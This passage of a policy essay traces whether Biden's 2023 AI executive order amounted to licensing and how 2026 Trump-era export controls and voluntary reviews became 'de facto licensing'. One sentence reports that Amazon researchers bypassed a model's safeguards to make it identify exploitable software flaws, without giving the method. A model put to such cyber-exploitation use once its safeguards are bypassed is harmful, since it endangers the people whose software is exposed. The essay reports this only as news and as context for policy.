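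Narayanan and colleagues were more guarded about the future. They wrote that the registry of large models might become "a stepping stone for licensing or liability requirements", or might serve purposes more compatible with openness. They also expected that, if reporting proved burdensome, some developers would keep their models just under the threshold to avoid it. In July 2024 another part of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, finished the study of open-weight models that the order had called for. It recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict such models for the time being, the opposite of what the critics had feared.

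### What supporters liked, and what they found missing

Supporters mostly praised the reporting rules for showing the government what the largest developers were doing. The economist Samuel Hammond welcomed the computing threshold as a line for "safety testing and disclosures". He argued that officials cannot regulate general-purpose systems use by use, because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities. He called the threshold the light-touch approach, but he was partly praising rules that did not yet exist, because he also expected the threshold to mark out the leading laboratories for special oversight.

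Narayanan and colleagues doubted that a computing threshold could identify which individual models were dangerous, but they thought the reports, taken together, could give the government a better picture of the risks. This modest benefit does not depend on the government later gaining the power to block a release.

Some defenders used confusing comparisons. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as Roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes as a voice of reason, understood the order as a duty to report large data centres. Roon compared this to telling the government about one's car and to having officials inspect a restaurant's kitchen. But a driver generally cannot use an unregistered car on public roads, and a restaurant that fails an inspection can lose its permit. Both are closer to licensing than anything in Section 4.2, so a reader who took the comparisons literally would accept the critics' description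 of the order.

Other people who wanted more oversight thought the order was too weak. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called the White House's fact sheet a good start that did not go far enough. Some readers of Mowshowitz's summary wanted a much lower threshold, since reporting is such a small burden on developers. Narayanan and colleagues noted a "glaring absence" of requirements to be open about training data, labour and the effects of AI products, and thought developers could get around the reporting duty.

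Mowshowitz wrote that licensing and liability were "conspicuously missing" from the order. He also thought people who wanted strong rules faced a risk that others would mistake the reporting requirements for real restrictions and conclude that the government had already dealt with the problem.

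## How did the word "licensing" become attached to the order?

Licensing was already a prominent proposal in Washington when Biden signed the order, and loose descriptions of the order's reporting rules made them sound like a form of licensing. But few people appear to have claimed outright that the order required a licence. Critics more often complained about its burdens or warned about what might come next. The label became common only in 2026, when commentators applied it to the Trump administration's handling of new models.

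### Licensing proposals before the order

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing and testing requirements for the most capable AI models. When a senator asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed a new agency that could license developers above a certain scale and take away their licences.

The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation that September. It called for an independent oversight body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have had to test its models before deployment, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. Congress never enacted the framework.

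Biden signed his order about seven weeks later. Like the two proposals, it focused on the most powerful models and on safety tests, so a casual reader could have assumed that it required licences too. But on 1 November 2023, two days after the signing, Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* listed a licensing regime among the things the order left out, and noted that Altman had embraced the idea. Axios also thought it unclear what the government could do if it disliked a company's test results, and the order gave officials no power to act on them.

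### The fact sheet and the first reports

Much of the ambiguity began with the White House. Jon Keegan and colleagues at The Markup, a technology news site, reprinted its fact sheet of 30 October 2023 with their own notes. In the fact sheet, the White House first described the reporting requirement fairly accurately, saying that developers of the riskiest models would have to notify the government when training them and share the results of their red-team tests. It then promised that these measures would "ensure AI systems are safe, secure, and trustworthy before companies make them public".

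Section 4.2 contains nothing like the fact sheet's promise. Officials could reasonably hope that a company would fix a dangerous model before release if it had to report the danger, but they could not ensure it. A reader who believed the fact sheet would naturally infer that someone in government could hold back an unsafe model.

On the day of the signing, Brown and Hummel (2023), two lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, told clients in *Executive Order Allows Federal Government to Regulate AI Models* that the order let the government enforce requirements on AI models "before the model can be used". They seem to have relied on the fact sheet, because their list of the order's requirements follows it closely. The only duty they list for AI developers is to disclose safety-test results and other critical information.

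One could defend their sentence by pointing out that developers had to report during training, before anyone used the model. But most clients would have taken it to mean that nobody could use a model until it had met the government's requirements, which was false.

Keegan made a different mistake in introducing the fact sheet, writing that NIST would be responsible for "certifying and testing AI tools". The order told NIST to write guidance on testing and help make test environments available, but gave it no role in certification. The difference matters because US administrative law treats a certificate as a kind of license.

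These two statements and the social-media posts about bans and limits come closest to outright errors about the order's text. Neither Keegan nor the two lawyers used the word "licence".

Other descriptions were merely ambiguous. When Trump revoked the order, O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, wrote for the Associated Press that it had required companies to share details of their most powerful systems "before they are unleashed to the public". The order set no such deadline, although a company that reported its training runs would normally have told the government about a model before releasing it. Their description is therefore roughly true, but almost the same words could describe a pre-approval rule.

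### Warnings, campaign promises and the revocation

Critics who feared stricter rules mostly distinguished what they predicted from what the order required. Thierer warned of a "back-door regulatory regime", but neither he nor Sinofsky said that the order required a licence. Narayanan and colleagues mentioned licensing only as a possible next step.

Someone retelling such a warning could easily shorten "this could lead to licensing" to "this is licensing." That may well have happened in conversation and on social media, but clear published examples are hard to find, and it would be unfair to blame the people who gave the original warnings.

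Trump's campaign attacked the order in broader terms. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", without mentioning licences or approval. According to Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who supported Trump in 2024, suggested that Biden's approach to AI would impose a tyranny beyond anything the last century's communists and fascists had imagined. This wildly exaggerates a duty to send reports to the Commerce Department, but it isn't a specific claim about what the order required.

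The administration's official reasons for revoking the order were also about burden. O'Brien and Parvini quoted it as saying that the order had "established unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI". The administration did not identify any restriction on release, though the word "deploying" might suggest one.

A week after the revocation, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* reported the remark, which Sacks made after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones. He complained that Biden had put American companies at a disadvantage, but did not say that they had needed permission. His complaint seems overstated, at least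 for the reporting requirement, which Commerce expected to affect 15 companies at most.

### Biden's licences for chips and model weights

Biden's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, often called the diffusion rule, did require licences. It controlled exports of advanced AI chips and model weights, and it sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes faced the tightest controls.

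The AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for buyers of small numbers of chips. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block on the Trump administration's plans to replace the rule, mentions dropping that exception as one possibility and a stricter worldwide licensing regime without tiers as another.

Biden did introduce AI export licences through the diffusion rule, and people could easily confuse that rule with the reporting requirement. But there is no good evidence that the claim about the 2023 order arose this way, and the rule appeared more than a year after the first misleading descriptions.

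### Trump's order of June 2026

The debate over licensing returned in April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May about reviewing such models, but he backed out, saying that it "could have been a blocker" to innovation. According to CIO Dive, technology executives and some of Trump's advisers had objected to the draft's review period of up to 90 days.

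Trump signed a revised version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 set out a review in three steps:

- Agencies would develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models".
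- Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they planned to release it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government would together choose partners for early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power systems and hospitals.

The 30 days came before the release to trusted partners. Some reports simplified this. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, for example, described testing up to 30 days before a public release.

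Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Biden's order had no such disclaimer, and including one might have prevented some of the confusion.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) interprets Section 3(c) as rejecting an "FDA for AI", an idea that had circulated in Washington for weeks. But the centre also saw the classified tests as groundwork for a mandatory regime, since a government must be able to identify dangerous models before it can block them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing or preclearance, and notes that major developers could decline to take part.

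The disclaimer only prevented officials from treating Section 3 as a source of licensing power. Section 5 of the order preserved any authority that agencies already had under other laws, including Commerce's power to require export licences.

### Why critics spoke of de facto licensing

Commerce used that power ten days later, in a letter of 12 June that put export controls on two Anthropic models: Fable 5, which the company had released to the public earlier that month, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer cybersecurity safeguards for vetted organisations. The controls covered "deemed exports", which include giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States. Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking users abroad, and it withdrew the models from everyone (Fortune, 2026).

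Officials were worried about a report in which Amazon researchers said they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify exploitable software flaws. Anthropic disputed the report's significance. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), the export controls also disrupted the NSA, which was using Mythos.

This was a formal licensing requirement but not pre-approval, because Commerce imposed it on exports, and only after Fable 5 was on the market. In practice, Americans lost access too.

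OpenAI's next launch looked more like pre-approval, because two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the company sent the government the names of prospective customers and officials responded with feedback. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

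Critics thought the company had little real choice. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, accused the government of turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime", which is close to Thierer's phrase about Biden's order in 2023. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, wrote of an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or transparency. Roytburg and Nolan quoted both.

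Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the fullest version of the argument in his article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He conceded that no single step had created a licensing regime, but argued that together the steps amounted to one. Two weeks before OpenAI's own launch, Commerce had forced a competitor's best models off the market, which Conner considered an implicit threat to any developer that might refuse a "voluntary" request. He also worried that officials could favour some companies over others, since the government had published no criteria and offered no appeal.

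Some of Trump's allies also objected. Sacks, who had left his government post by then, warned that limiting access to American models would depart from the strategy for winning the AI race. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported his comments and those of investors and executives who wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

The restrictions lasted less than a month. On 26 June Commerce let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "a license is no longer required", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to measures against the misuse of Fable 5, and said that more than 99% of the time, a new safety filter blocked the bypass Amazon had reported.

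OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. By then the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had run further tests. An anonymous source told Axios that the administration had given the company the "green light", but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quoted a White House official who rejected that description: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that release decisions rested entirely with the companies, and pointed to Trump's June order, which Axios described as barring mandatory licensing.

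The official was right that no law required OpenAI to wait for consent. The official's appeal to the June order is weaker, because the order's disclaimer does not bar licensing under other laws, as Anthropic had just found out. De facto licensing also needs no formal rule. OpenAI had wanted a wider launch but delayed it, let officials review its first customers, and released the model to everyone only after more government testing. The term "de facto licensing" therefore fits the GPT-5.6 release fairly well. It is harder to judge from one launch whether this became a lasting system.

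### Where federal review stands

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

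That secrecy makes the dispute over de facto licensing hard to settle. Outsiders cannot check whether the framework lets a developer ignore the government's concerns, or what happens to a company that declines to take part.

Trump and six AI companies also signed an accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

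On 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". An auditor hired by a company may influence its decision to release a model, but that is different from government approval.

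As of early December 2026, federal review of AI models before release is formally voluntary, and no general federal rule requires a licence to release one.

### How commentators now describe Biden's order

The events of 2026 made Biden's reporting requirement look mild. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at leading AI companies told Politico that Trump's improvised approach was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. Many in the industry had backed Trump because they expected less regulation. Conner wrote that Biden's order contained only two main kinds of regulation, on AI companies and cloud companies, and that both were small compared with the new system. Conner wanted Congress to constrain Trump's approach, so the contrast suited his argument, but his account of Biden's order is accurate.

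Trump's June order is less specific. Its opening section credits his administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers but does not list them.

News reports, including those by CIO Dive and by Roytburg and Nolan, usually described the old rule as requiring companies to "submit" safety tests to the government. The verb is accurate enough, since companies had to send in their test results, but people also submit applications, so a reader could imagine an official grading the tests and deciding whether the model passed.

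Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, made the opposite mistake. In May 2026 he contrasted Trump's plans with a "voluntary, fairly light touch program" under Biden, and linked to the 2023 order as the source of a push for voluntary testing. The testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 were voluntary, but the reports under Section 4.2 of the order were compulsory.
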